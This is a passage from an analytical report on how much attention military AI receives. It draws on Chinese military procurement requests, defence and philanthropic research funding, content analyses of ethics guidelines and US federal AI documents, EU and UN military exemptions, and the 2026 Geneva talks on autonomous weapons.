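China does not publish a comparable breakdown, but its military does advertise for suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army issued in 2023 and 2024. These requests describe what the military wants and invite companies to bid for the work.

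The researchers found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset, checking the Chinese originals. They counted hardware that might later run AI as "AI-related" but excluded medical systems. That exclusion makes the collection cleaner in one respect than the counts of defence papers, which included many on soldiers' mental health.

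Many requests were for decision-support systems. The army wanted software to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data, and software to help commanders plan their response to major events. One request was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Requests on targeting were mostly for ways to find, identify and track targets. They included sonar analysis to detect submarines, better homing for torpedoes, and algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit.

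Other requests had little direct connection to combat. The army asked for forecasts of tides and fog, translation from Ukrainian, and a language model to spot early signs of an epidemic. It wanted more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses for a single security system. It also asked for a library of deepfakes (faked video and audio of people) in at least ten languages, and for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet.

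Probasco and colleagues give no total value for the requests. Most had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers take this as a sign that the army is trying out prototypes. They did not count requests by task, because many were vague or combined several tasks, and they left most robots and autonomous vehicles for a later report. The study therefore shows the range of things the army wants to try, but not what share of its effort goes to targeting or how China's spending compares with America's.

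In his commentary for AI Frontiers, Peter Singer writes that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once" in the study's 9,000 requests. Probasco and colleagues do not report this finding or discuss nuclear decisions in their account of the requests.

Even if Singer is right, the absence of requests about nuclear decisions is fairly weak evidence. The requests were public and partly meant to attract companies that had never worked for the army, and the army probably wouldn't buy parts of a nuclear command system that way. The absence is still some evidence, because the army was surprisingly open about offensive cyber operations and tracking satellites. Other requests could still affect nuclear forces. For example, the United States keeps some of its nuclear missiles on submarines, and software that made those submarines easier to find could worry American nuclear planners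 even if it had no role in launch decisions.

### Military money in universities

Defence agencies also pay for research that universities publish as ordinary computer science. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied US defence calls for grant applications from 2007 to 2023, mainly those aimed at AI researchers. They argue that calls for "basic research" still recruit academics into plans for fighting wars, and that the label shelters researchers from moral questions. For example, someone paid to make machine learning more reliable in general may never have to ask how the army will use it.

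They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a funding call praises the progress of a military technology, admits that a difficulty remains, and treats the difficulty as a reason for more research. This makes it harder to distinguish money for risk research from money for improving the technology. A grant to fix a target detector that fails in fog responds to a risk, but it buys the army a better detector. The work would count as risk research only if the team also studied when the detector fails and whether anyone should rely on it.

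Reading grant calls closely can show what funders wanted, but not what researchers then did or how much university AI research the military pays for. Budget figures give only a rough idea of scale. DARPA, which pays teams in universities and companies instead of running its own laboratories, requested $241.8 million for AI programmes in 2026, a little under 60 per cent of the NSF's $412 million. Knowing who paid for a paper can reveal a military interest that a count by subject misses, because some other funders support only civilian research.

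### Grants to study the risks

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving away money, argued in its 2022 report *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* that donors were neglecting military AI. It gave three reasons. The largest organisations in the field concentrated on humanitarian harm, such as a weapon killing the wrong people, and paid less attention to whether AI could start or widen a war between great powers. The few researchers who studied these strategic dangers had even less funding. And the charity thought the most popular remedy, a treaty banning "killer robots", was not the one most likely to work.

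The charity recommended research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures, which are steps that rival states take to make each other less nervous. It also thought talks should start with the states most likely to use autonomous weapons rather than with all states.

The third reason differs from the other two because a campaign for a ban still counts as attention to military AI, even if a donor thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. The case is therefore strongest for one part of the subject, the effect of AI on the chances of war. Founders Pledge also raises money for this kind of work, which gives it some incentive to find that the field needs more. Its conclusion may still be right, but actual grants are better evidence.

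According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave $1.67 million to ten grantees that year. The largest grant, $400,000, went to a joint project of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute on how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun. The project also covers "dead hand" systems, meant to retaliate even if an attack has killed the leaders, and the possible effects of advanced AI agents. Pacific Forum received $250,000 for unofficial talks among American, Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear weapons and related subjects. Another $100,000 went to a school for arms-control negotiators that is adding AI to its curriculum.

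Most of the other grants were about AI, but not mainly about its military use. They included funding for talks on AI governance in north-east Asia and for journalism about AI. Two concerned AI and biological risks. The two grants most directly about AI in armed or nuclear forces, for the war-termination project and the negotiators' school, come to $500,000, or about 30 per cent of the total. This is a generous count, because only part of the larger grant is about AI.

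All ten grants together cost less than half as much as one of the Patriot missiles in the Pentagon's 2027 request, which work out at about $4.3 million each. This mainly shows that research and meetings are cheap. Doubling the fund's grants could make a large difference to a field with few researchers, even though it would barely change the ratio between spending on weapons and spending on studying them.

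A lack of donations was only part of what held the fund back. It took in $8.25 million in 2025 and still had $7.46 million in early December, more than four times what it had granted that year. Founders Pledge says much of the money arrived late in the year and that it will spend most of it in the coming quarters. It has also said that it sometimes creates projects when it cannot find good ones, and in its 2022 report it complained of a shortage of talent as well as money.

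Funders can make larger grants when they pool their money. In 2025 Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Carnegie set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, and the Global Challenges Foundation joined later. The consortium's first call for projects drew nearly 500 applications. It chose 12 and awarded them $5.44 million in total, an average of about $450,000 each.

The consortium funded about one application in forty. That suggests many people want to work on nuclear risk, although outsiders cannot tell how many of the rejected proposals were good. The published summary does not give the number of projects that concern AI, so the $5.44 million is an upper limit on what the consortium gave in this round to research on AI in nuclear forces, and the true amount could be close to zero.

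Grants from the fund and the consortium total about $7.1 million, counting only once a small grant that appears in both. This figure leaves out grants that foundations make on their own and includes work on pandemics and on AI in general, so it is not a total for nuclear-security philanthropy. The consortium's members formed it because they thought most promising projects on nuclear risk needed more money than one funder could provide, which suggests that the field has few donors.

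### How much the other funders gave

Singer thinks research on AI and nuclear war has plenty of money, or at least that the money goes to the wrong question. He names ten funders. Three are part of the US government: the Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration. The others are the AI company Anthropic, the think tank RAND, and the grant-makers Carnegie, MacArthur, Smith Richardson, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

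AI Frontiers gives no amount for any funder on Singer's list, only a combined "millions of dollars". A funder that gave $50,000 for a workshop would appear on the list alongside one that gave $5 million. The other figures in this section do not supply the missing amounts. Carnegie contributed to the consortium's $5.44 million, but the consortium has not published each member's share. The National Nuclear Security Administration requested $82.3 million for AI research in 2026, but the budget table does not show whether any of it was for studying the risk that AI could start a war.

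Singer also estimates the wider field of research on existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival) at several billion dollars across leading universities. He does not break that figure down, and it is hard to reconcile with the size of the publicly known grants. Even if it is right, most of that research presumably concerns AI systems in general, so the figure would not show how much went to research on military or nuclear uses.

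By a rough calculation, Singer and Founders Pledge could both be right about the money. If Singer's "scores" of projects means sixty, and each cost as much as the average project in the consortium, the total would be about $27 million over several years. It could easily be lower, since running a simulated nuclear crisis with language models costs far less than a year of diplomacy between experts from three governments. Twenty-seven million dollars is a lot for a few dozen scholars studying whether an AI would launch nuclear weapons, but it is about a twentieth of the $500 million the Pentagon wants for the smallest AI item in its 2027 request.

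## What ethics guidelines and government documents cover

Guidelines, bills and agency plans are better evidence of which subjects their writers thought about than budgets, which show what governments want to own. Two studies of such texts seem to contradict each other. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) found that eight of 22 major guidelines discuss military or dual-use questions, while 18 discuss privacy. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 per cent of US federal documents on AI mention national security and only 25 per cent mention health care.

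Military AI seems to be a side issue for people who write about ethics and the main issue for people who write policy, in large part because the researchers made different comparisons. Hagendorff compared a military topic with ethical principles such as privacy, while Hung and colleagues compared one area of use with another. Even in the federal documents, the risk of weapons and cyberattacks comes up less often than the risk to privacy.

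### Coding rules and depth

The results of a content analysis depend on which documents it studies (its corpus) and on its rule for deciding whether a document covers a subject. People or a language model can apply the rule. Two coders can check the results by applying the rule to the same documents separately and comparing their answers.

For breadth, Hung and colleagues count every document that mentions a subject, however briefly. A long bill on hospital software would count as covering military AI if one sentence let army doctors use the software, though a rule requiring a full paragraph would exclude it. Depth is the share of those documents that discuss the subject in detail, so a subject mentioned in ten documents and discussed in detail in four has a depth of 40 per cent.

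Depth is unreliable for subjects that few documents mention. Only nine of the federal documents mention the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, and one treats them in detail, which gives a depth of 11 per cent. A tenth document that treated them in detail would raise the depth to 20 per cent.

### Ethics guidelines

Hagendorff selected guidelines intended to cover AI ethics as a whole, including principles from the European Commission's expert group, the Obama administration, a Beijing research academy and several large technology companies. He counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, but relaxed this rule for guidelines that consist entirely of brief mentions. This exception was hard to avoid because Microsoft's principles run to 75 words, while the longest guideline, from the engineers' association IEEE, runs to more than 108,000.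 As a result, a brief mention in a short guideline can count as much as a chapter in a long one.

In an often-cited 2019 preprint, Hagendorff reviewed 21 guidelines and marked seven (33 per cent) as covering "dual-use problem, military, AI arms race" and 17 (81 per cent) as covering privacy. The seven included Google's principles, the Montréal Declaration and the Asilomar principles from the Future of Life Institute. The published version adds a report from the AI Now Institute, which probably explains why the counts rise to eight and 18. The shares hardly change, at 36 and 82 per cent.

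Hagendorff counts eight of 22 guidelines as covering military uses of AI, which is more than the near-silence that Current Affairs complains of. The count is generous, because a guideline could be included for expressing concern about countries racing to build AI, even if it didn't mention weapons. But eight is low given that Hagendorff himself puts military use first among the malevolent uses of AI. It is also one fewer than the nine that cover the future of employment.

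His selection rules probably lowered the military count. He left out texts on a single aspect of AI ethics, texts about one country, and guidelines on robotics. The first rule would have excluded a declaration against autonomous weapons. It also excluded guidelines on medical AI, so the table cannot show whether medicine gets more attention than defence. The closest category to medicine, "field-specific deliberations", combines health, the military and transport.

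In a larger review from the same period, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents and sorted their contents under 11 principles, from transparency (in 73 documents) to solidarity (in six). None of the principles is about weapons or military use, though cyberwarfare appears as an example of harm to avoid, and "peace" is one of the words coded under doing good.

Going by titles, which is a crude measure, at least five of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed are specifically about health, and none is specifically about armed forces. The five health documents come from the Royal College of Physicians, the British health department, the American Medical Association, the organisation Future Advocacy and a group of radiology societies. No defence ministry issued any of the 84. The closest to a military document is a report on malicious uses of AI,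 which a security think tank helped to write.

A difference of five to none is weak evidence for a claim about the whole field. Defence also has its own ethics literature, which a general review can miss. For example, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) cites a 2021 article by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi on ethical principles for AI in national defence.

No larger review seems to have counted weapons as a separate category, so Hagendorff's table remains the best count of its kind, even though its newest documents date from 2019. At least one document in the table is out of date. The Verge reported in February 2025 that Google had dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons.

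### The federal documents

Hung and colleagues, half of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took their documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Arnold, Schiff and colleagues introduced the archive in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. Hung and colleagues kept 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These documents include bills, laws, executive orders and agency documents.

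Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, scored each document from 1 to 3 for each of 14 sectors of the economy. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the sector. A 2 means it mentions the sector but has no more than a few sentences on how to govern AI there. A 3 means it clearly describes measures, controls or obligations, usually in several sentences. One document can score 3 for several sectors.

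The table gives the results for the sectors that matter most here, with two others for comparison.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents that treat it in detail | Share of 684 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 60.7% | 282 | 41.2% | 68.0% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57.3% | 269 | 39.3% | 68.6% |
| Education | 220 | 32.2% | 52 | 7.6% | 23.6% |
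| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 24.9% | 67 | 9.8% | 39.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 13.6% | 36 | 5.3% | 38.7% |

National security has 2.4 times as many mentions as health care and 4.2 times as many detailed treatments. Education has more mentions than health care but fewer detailed treatments, perhaps because federal documents often name universities as partners in other projects. Climate has no sector of its own. The nearest category is environmental harm caused by AI, such as data centres' energy use. Thirty-eight documents mention this kind of harm, and two treat it in detail.

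There is some reason to doubt the coding in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025). Before using a language model on the whole archive, the researchers ran a pilot that, according to CSET, compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, and they chose the model that did best. Six documents is a very small test for an archive of more than 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, also warns that the model tends to record coverage that isn't there when a text contains a lot of governance language. The counts are therefore probably too high. Nobody knows whether the inflation is proportionally the same in every sector, but it would have to be very uneven to erase a lead of four to one.

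*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) extends the project's mapping to more than 1,000 documents. National security is again among the four most covered sectors, along with public administration, scientific research and information. Hotels, restaurants and property are among the least covered. This only weakly confirms the earlier finding, because the 684 federal documents come from the same archive and make up most of the larger set. The larger set also cannot show whether other governments write about defence as much as the American government does.

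### Vulnerability according to 272 experts

Hung and colleagues compared the counts with expert opinion on which sectors AI could hurt most, since there is little reason to cover every sector equally. The ratings come from a Delphi survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons in between.

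The survey had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each of 24 risks, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), but only for risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues counted a result as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

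This panel was not a random sample of experts. Some participants nominated themselves, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design. This is relevant because finance ranks so high, although Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

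A more basic difficulty is that vulnerability refers to harm a sector might suffer. One expert described national security both as a target for AI-enabled attacks and as a field where failures could spread into international crises. But if an army's drone kills bystanders in another country, most of the harm falls outside the army. A defence ministry could therefore be quite safe from AI and still be a great danger to other people.

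The survey's severity ratings are closer to the concerns of critics of military AI. On average, the experts gave a 21 per cent chance that AI-related weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, they gave a 12 per cent chance. Weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice when experts picked their three greatest worries. But this category covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a criminal using a chatbot, so the survey doesn't show how much of the 21 per cent comes from armed forces. The estimate is also far higher than those from forecasting tournaments, partly because the tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe.

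### Why the national security gap grows

Hung and colleagues convert each rating of a sector's vulnerability to a risk into a number from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. They then calculate what share of the documents that mention the risk also mention the sector, and subtract this share from the converted rating to get the gap. For example, experts agreed that national security is among the sectors most vulnerable to false or misleading information, but only 44 per cent of the documents on that risk mention national security.

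A second version of the gap includes depth, D, by replacing the share S with √(S × D′), where D′ = 0.1 + 0.9D so that it never reaches zero. For each sector, the team squares the 24 gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives extra weight to the largest gaps.

National security is one of the better covered sectors on breadth alone, but its gap widens when depth is also counted. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. Both sectors have the maximum vulnerability, 1, and the same depth, 30 per cent, so D′ is 0.37.

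| | Widely mentioned sector | Rarely mentioned sector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents on the risk that mention the sector | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gap from breadth alone | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Coverage with depth, √(S × D′) | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Gap with depth | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The same depth widens one gap and narrows the other. The combined figure always falls between S and D′, so it can drop further for a sector with many mentions. The widening is therefore partly arithmetic and does not show that national security documents are shallower than others.

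Measures on AI in national security are among the most detailed in the corpus, with a depth of 68 per cent. This figure and the D in the formula probably refer to different things. The 68 per cent counts any detailed measure on AI in national security, while the formula is applied to each risk separately and seems to require some detail about the risk as well. No risk in the corpus has a depth above 45 per cent. For example, a law can give exact instructions for a programme that uses AI to plan aerial refuelling but contain at most one line on how the software might fail.

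When depth is included, finance and health care have the largest gaps. National security is not far behind, and it swaps places with health care if the 0.1 in the formula is changed to 0.05. National security therefore looks about as poorly covered as health care, relative to its vulnerability, even though it has more than twice as many documents, the most of any sector. Hung and colleagues say the scores only rank sectors and do not measure how much regulation is missing.

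### Defence acts, section by section

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and authorises spending for the Pentagon and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, for the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programmes. AGORA stores each section on AI in these acts as a separate document, as it does with other laws that mix AI with unrelated subjects. This greatly raises the count for national security, because defence acts contain many such sections.

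The defence share of AI legislation enacted by Congress depends on whether one counts documents or whole laws. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) reports that the AGORA archive had 147 documents from laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 (76 per cent) came from just five defence acts, for the fiscal years 2021 to 2025. The other 36 came from 19 laws, so defence acts made up only five of the 24 laws, or 21 per cent.

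The defence act for 2026, signed in December 2025, adds 37 sections, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. If the MIT corpus includes them all, about 148 of its documents, or 22 per cent, are sections of enacted defence acts.

A harsh test is to remove all 148, assuming that every one discusses national security in detail and none mentions health care. Of the remaining 536 documents, 267 (50 per cent) would mention national security and 170 (32 per cent) would mention health care. National security would be discussed in detail in 134 documents, and health care in 67. The ratio of national security to health care would fall from 2.4 to 1.6 for mentions, and from 4.2 to 2.0 for detailed discussions.

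Splitting therefore explains a good part of the lead, but probably not all of it. The correction could be too small, because the archive may have split defence bills that never passed, or earlier drafts of bills that passed.

The corpus also gives a bill that died in committee the same weight as a major executive order. If Congress enacted only a few AI sections besides the 37 in the rest of 2025, enacted laws make up little more than a quarter of the 684 documents. The rest are proposals and texts from the White House or agencies. Counting the documents measures what officials and legislators wrote about, which is a reasonable definition of attention, but it shows little about which rules are binding.

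AGORA also leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Hung and colleagues point out that finance and health care already have heavy regulation of this sort, so the low counts for those sectors may make patients and bank customers look less protected than they are. The armed forces have general rules too, including the laws of war. AGORA also omits secret documents, most of which presumably concern national security. AI laws in other countries might not give a fairer count, because some exempt military uses altogether.

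### Promoting and restraining military AI

"National security" in the MIT study also covers much more than weapons. It includes military operations, defence strategy, diplomacy and foreign affairs, so the 2026 defence act's plan to promote AI in embassies counts. Other sections of defence acts deal with the ordinary running of an army. ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 233*, for example, is about using digital data for maintenance. A section of the 2021 act allows grants for teaching subjects such as AI to school-age cadets, which could count as both education and national security.

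Nobody seems to have counted how many of these texts restrain military AI and how many promote it. The nearest evidence is a second post by Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, who sorted the same 147 enacted documents by what they do. Most of the documents order studies or evaluations, support AI work with money or training, bring people together, or call for further policies. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems. More documents propose strategies, such as support or new institutions, than deal with risks or harms. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam suggest that Congress may be more interested in harnessing AI than in its downsides.

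Security is the most common risk in these documents, and more than half of the texts on security concern cybersecurity. A rule that protects a targeting system from hackers is useful but does not limit what the system may target. A few texts come closer to restraint by addressing the appropriate use of autonomous weapons or calling for guidance on human oversight.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's summaries of eight sections from the 2026 act give a more concrete picture. Five mainly promote AI or drones:

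- research institutes for defence AI
- shared environments for testing and training AI
- storage of biological data for use with AI
- support for makers of small drones
- the programme for embassies

Two sections impose restrictions, both aimed at foreign rivals. One bans AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and related firms from Pentagon systems, and the other limits American investment in AI and other technologies abroad. The remaining section creates a committee to plan both for adopting very advanced AI and for reducing its risks. None of the eight sections, as summarised, forbids a military use of AI.

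The observatory's editors picked these sections to show variety, so five in eight is not an estimate for the whole act. An older provision, ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 232*, fits the same pattern. It lets the Pentagon collect military data and share it with companies so that they can build AI for the Pentagon to buy. The section also provides for tools to find errors in the data, which would probably make the resulting AI safer, but its purpose is to get the Pentagon more AI. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, expected the 2026 act to affect the use of AI in war and intelligence for decades.

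In the MIT data, only 112 of the 684 documents mention the risk of "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Even if all 112 also mention national security, at least 303 of the 415 documents that mention national security (73 per cent) do not mention this risk. The appendix appears to have swapped the descriptions of this risk and of fraud, which 160 documents mention. If the counts were swapped too, the minimum would be 255 (61 per cent).

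Many of the 303 documents may discuss other dangers. In the corpus, 332 documents mention security weaknesses in AI systems and 261 mention unreliable performance. But the fact that 61 per cent of federal AI documents cover national security does not mean that most of them discuss the consequences of using AI to help kill people.

### Why guidelines and federal documents seem to disagree

The federal documents look much more like Hagendorff's guidelines when they are coded by risk, because privacy then comes up more often than weapons. Privacy appears as a risk in 184 documents (27 per cent), and weapons and cyberattacks in 112 (16 per cent). Each gets detailed treatment in 48 documents (7 per cent). If the counts for fraud and weapons were swapped, weapons would get detailed treatment in 62 documents, more than privacy, but would still be mentioned less often. National security looks dominant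 only in comparison with other sectors.

The military totals are also closer than they first appear. Hagendorff counted a topic only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, which is more like the MIT study's detailed treatment than a mere mention. On that basis, 36 per cent of his guidelines cover military or dual-use questions, and 41 per cent of federal documents cover national security in detail. The categories differ too much for the five-point gap to be meaningful.

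Some real disagreement remains, and the writers' jobs probably explain most of it. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, 24 were written for the issuer's own members or staff. A telephone company that writes principles for its engineers has much more reason to discuss customer data than missiles. Software also can't settle whether an army should have autonomous weapons, and Hagendorff says the most popular issues, such as privacy and fairness, are those for which engineers can build a technical fix.

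Congress, by contrast, has to decide every year what the armed forces may buy and do. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, legislators of both parties regard the defence act as a bill that must pass, which makes it an attractive place to put an AI provision that might fail on its own. It is harder to find such a reliable bill for a provision on AI in schools. Congress could therefore produce many texts on military AI even in years when hardly any of its members thought much about the dangers.

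## Military exemptions in AI law and the separate talks on military AI

The US Congress puts much of its AI policy into defence acts. European governments and the United Nations mostly write general AI rules that leave out the armed forces, and discuss military AI in separate forums. The general rules include a binding EU law, while the military forums have produced many declarations but no treaty.

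These exemptions could affect research attention, because governments tend to ask for studies, standards and test results on the subjects their rules cover. The exemptions do not measure that attention directly.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies directly in all member states. Article 2(3), quoted in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The exemption also covers systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

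The scope of the military exemption depends largely on the word "exclusively". Lawmakers explain the word in Recital 24, one of the introductory notes that guide courts in interpreting the Act. The table applies the recital to hypothetical cases.

| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells target-recognition software only to an army | No |
| The army lends the software to the police, who use it to watch a demonstration | Yes, to the police use |
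| The company sells the software to both armies and police forces | Yes, to the company and the police, but not to the army's use |
| An army buys a civilian program for mapping floods and uses it to choose targets | No, not to the army's use |

The Act therefore applies to military AI once it is put to civilian use, but exempts the military use of civilian AI. The maker of the flood program still has to meet any duties that apply to its civilian product. An army using the program might benefit from those checks, but they would cover how it finds floodwater, not how it performs in military use.

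The European Commission's first draft had a narrower exemption, which covered only military purposes and only where the use fell under the EU's common foreign and security policy. ECNL (2022), a European civil-society group, objected that neither the draft nor the EU treaty defined "military purposes". The treaty refers instead to decisions and operations with "military or defence implications", which could be read broadly or narrowly. The final Act still does not define the term, and it extends the exemption to defence and national security.

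The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 2 in July 2026, replacing two paragraphs and adding another, but it did not change the military exemption. The regulation aimed to simplify compliance for companies, so the lack of change is weak evidence of whether anyone reconsidered the exemption.

### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention can bind only the states that ratify it. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence without conditions. It also lets each state choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that the state still respects international law, including human rights law.

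The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. The United States drafted the resolution, which calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and limits that phrase to systems in the non-military domain. The resolution is a recommendation, so states have no legal duty to follow it.

In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments on AI, again without a vote. The panel is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its mandate also covers only non-military uses, so it could report on errors in software that reads X-rays but not in software that picks targets.

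A newer UN text, a Russian draft on AI governance, has the same limit. The General Assembly's economic committee approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

Countries argued a good deal over the draft, but none of the objections reported by EconoTimes concerned its omission of military AI. The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the substantive discussions there had happened. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly on procedural grounds.

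The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. This scope excludes specialised systems, whether military or civilian, such as a detector that can only find tanks or one that can only find tumours. The report therefore leaves out much of the AI that armies use to find targets, though it does discuss whether general-purpose models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

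### The reasons for the exemptions

One reason EU lawmakers give in Recital 24 for exempting the armed forces is that, under the EU treaty, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from its work, so the people who drafted its AI convention had little choice but to leave defence out.

This is a good reason for the EU not to write rules for national armies, but each government could still apply similar standards to its own forces.

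The lawmakers' other reason is that public international law, mainly international humanitarian law (the law of war), is better suited to governing AI in the use of lethal force. This argument is strongest for weapons and much weaker for software that screens recruits or translates documents, which is also exempt but hardly covered by the law of war.

Even for weapons, experts disagree about whether the existing law is enough. CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a paper from a Canadian think tank, describes both positions. Some experts fear that writing new rules would draw attention and resources away from applying the old ones. Others accept that the old rules apply but want governments to spell out how. The second position seems more convincing for targeting software. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, but it sets no limit on how often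 a detector may mistake a bus for a military truck before an army has to stop using it.

Diplomats may also leave weapons out because this makes it easier to agree on AI. For the UN texts this is an inference, and the votes only partly support it. In late 2024 the General Assembly easily passed a resolution on military AI. In committee, 165 states voted for it and only Russia and North Korea voted against. Russia's 2026 draft left out military uses and still split the committee almost evenly. States can evidently agree on non-binding statements about military AI, but binding rules are much harder, as the talks in Geneva show.

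The main objection to the exemptions is that the same system can serve both exempt and regulated purposes. A December 2024 post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog makes this point about national security, which is exempt but hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers. An agency that uses face recognition to look for a terrorist suspect in a railway station could plausibly describe the search as either.

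According to the blog post, the exemption also departs from EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law still applied when governments made telephone companies keep or hand over data for national security. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts national security uses even when a private company carries them out. A future ruling could narrow the exemption. For now, it depends on the purpose of the use, which is usually stated by the government using the system.

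### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Each of its five protocols covers a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The talks produced 11 guiding principles in 2019 and little else for years afterwards. On 5 September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons. This was a step towards possible treaty talks, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted to start before the end of the year.

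Two timetables for the treaty talks had been proposed by late October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries, more than are party to the CCW, voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October. The resolution could not create binding rules and did not change the consensus rule in Geneva.

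The decisive conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Some of his account is second-hand because much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text still in dispute. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which according to Løvold nobody seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then dropped the word "protocol" to win over Russia and the United States. At around 2:00 on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including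 prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

Attendees described the outcome very differently. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said the parties had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she admitted that the glass might be half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

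Thöni is right that states agreed to work on a text by 2028, but they did not agree that it would be binding or that it would prohibit anything, and Russia or the United States can still block it at the end. Løvold concludes that countries that want a treaty will have to pursue one elsewhere. Governments have done this before, banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through treaties outside this convention, but neither Russia nor the United States joined them.

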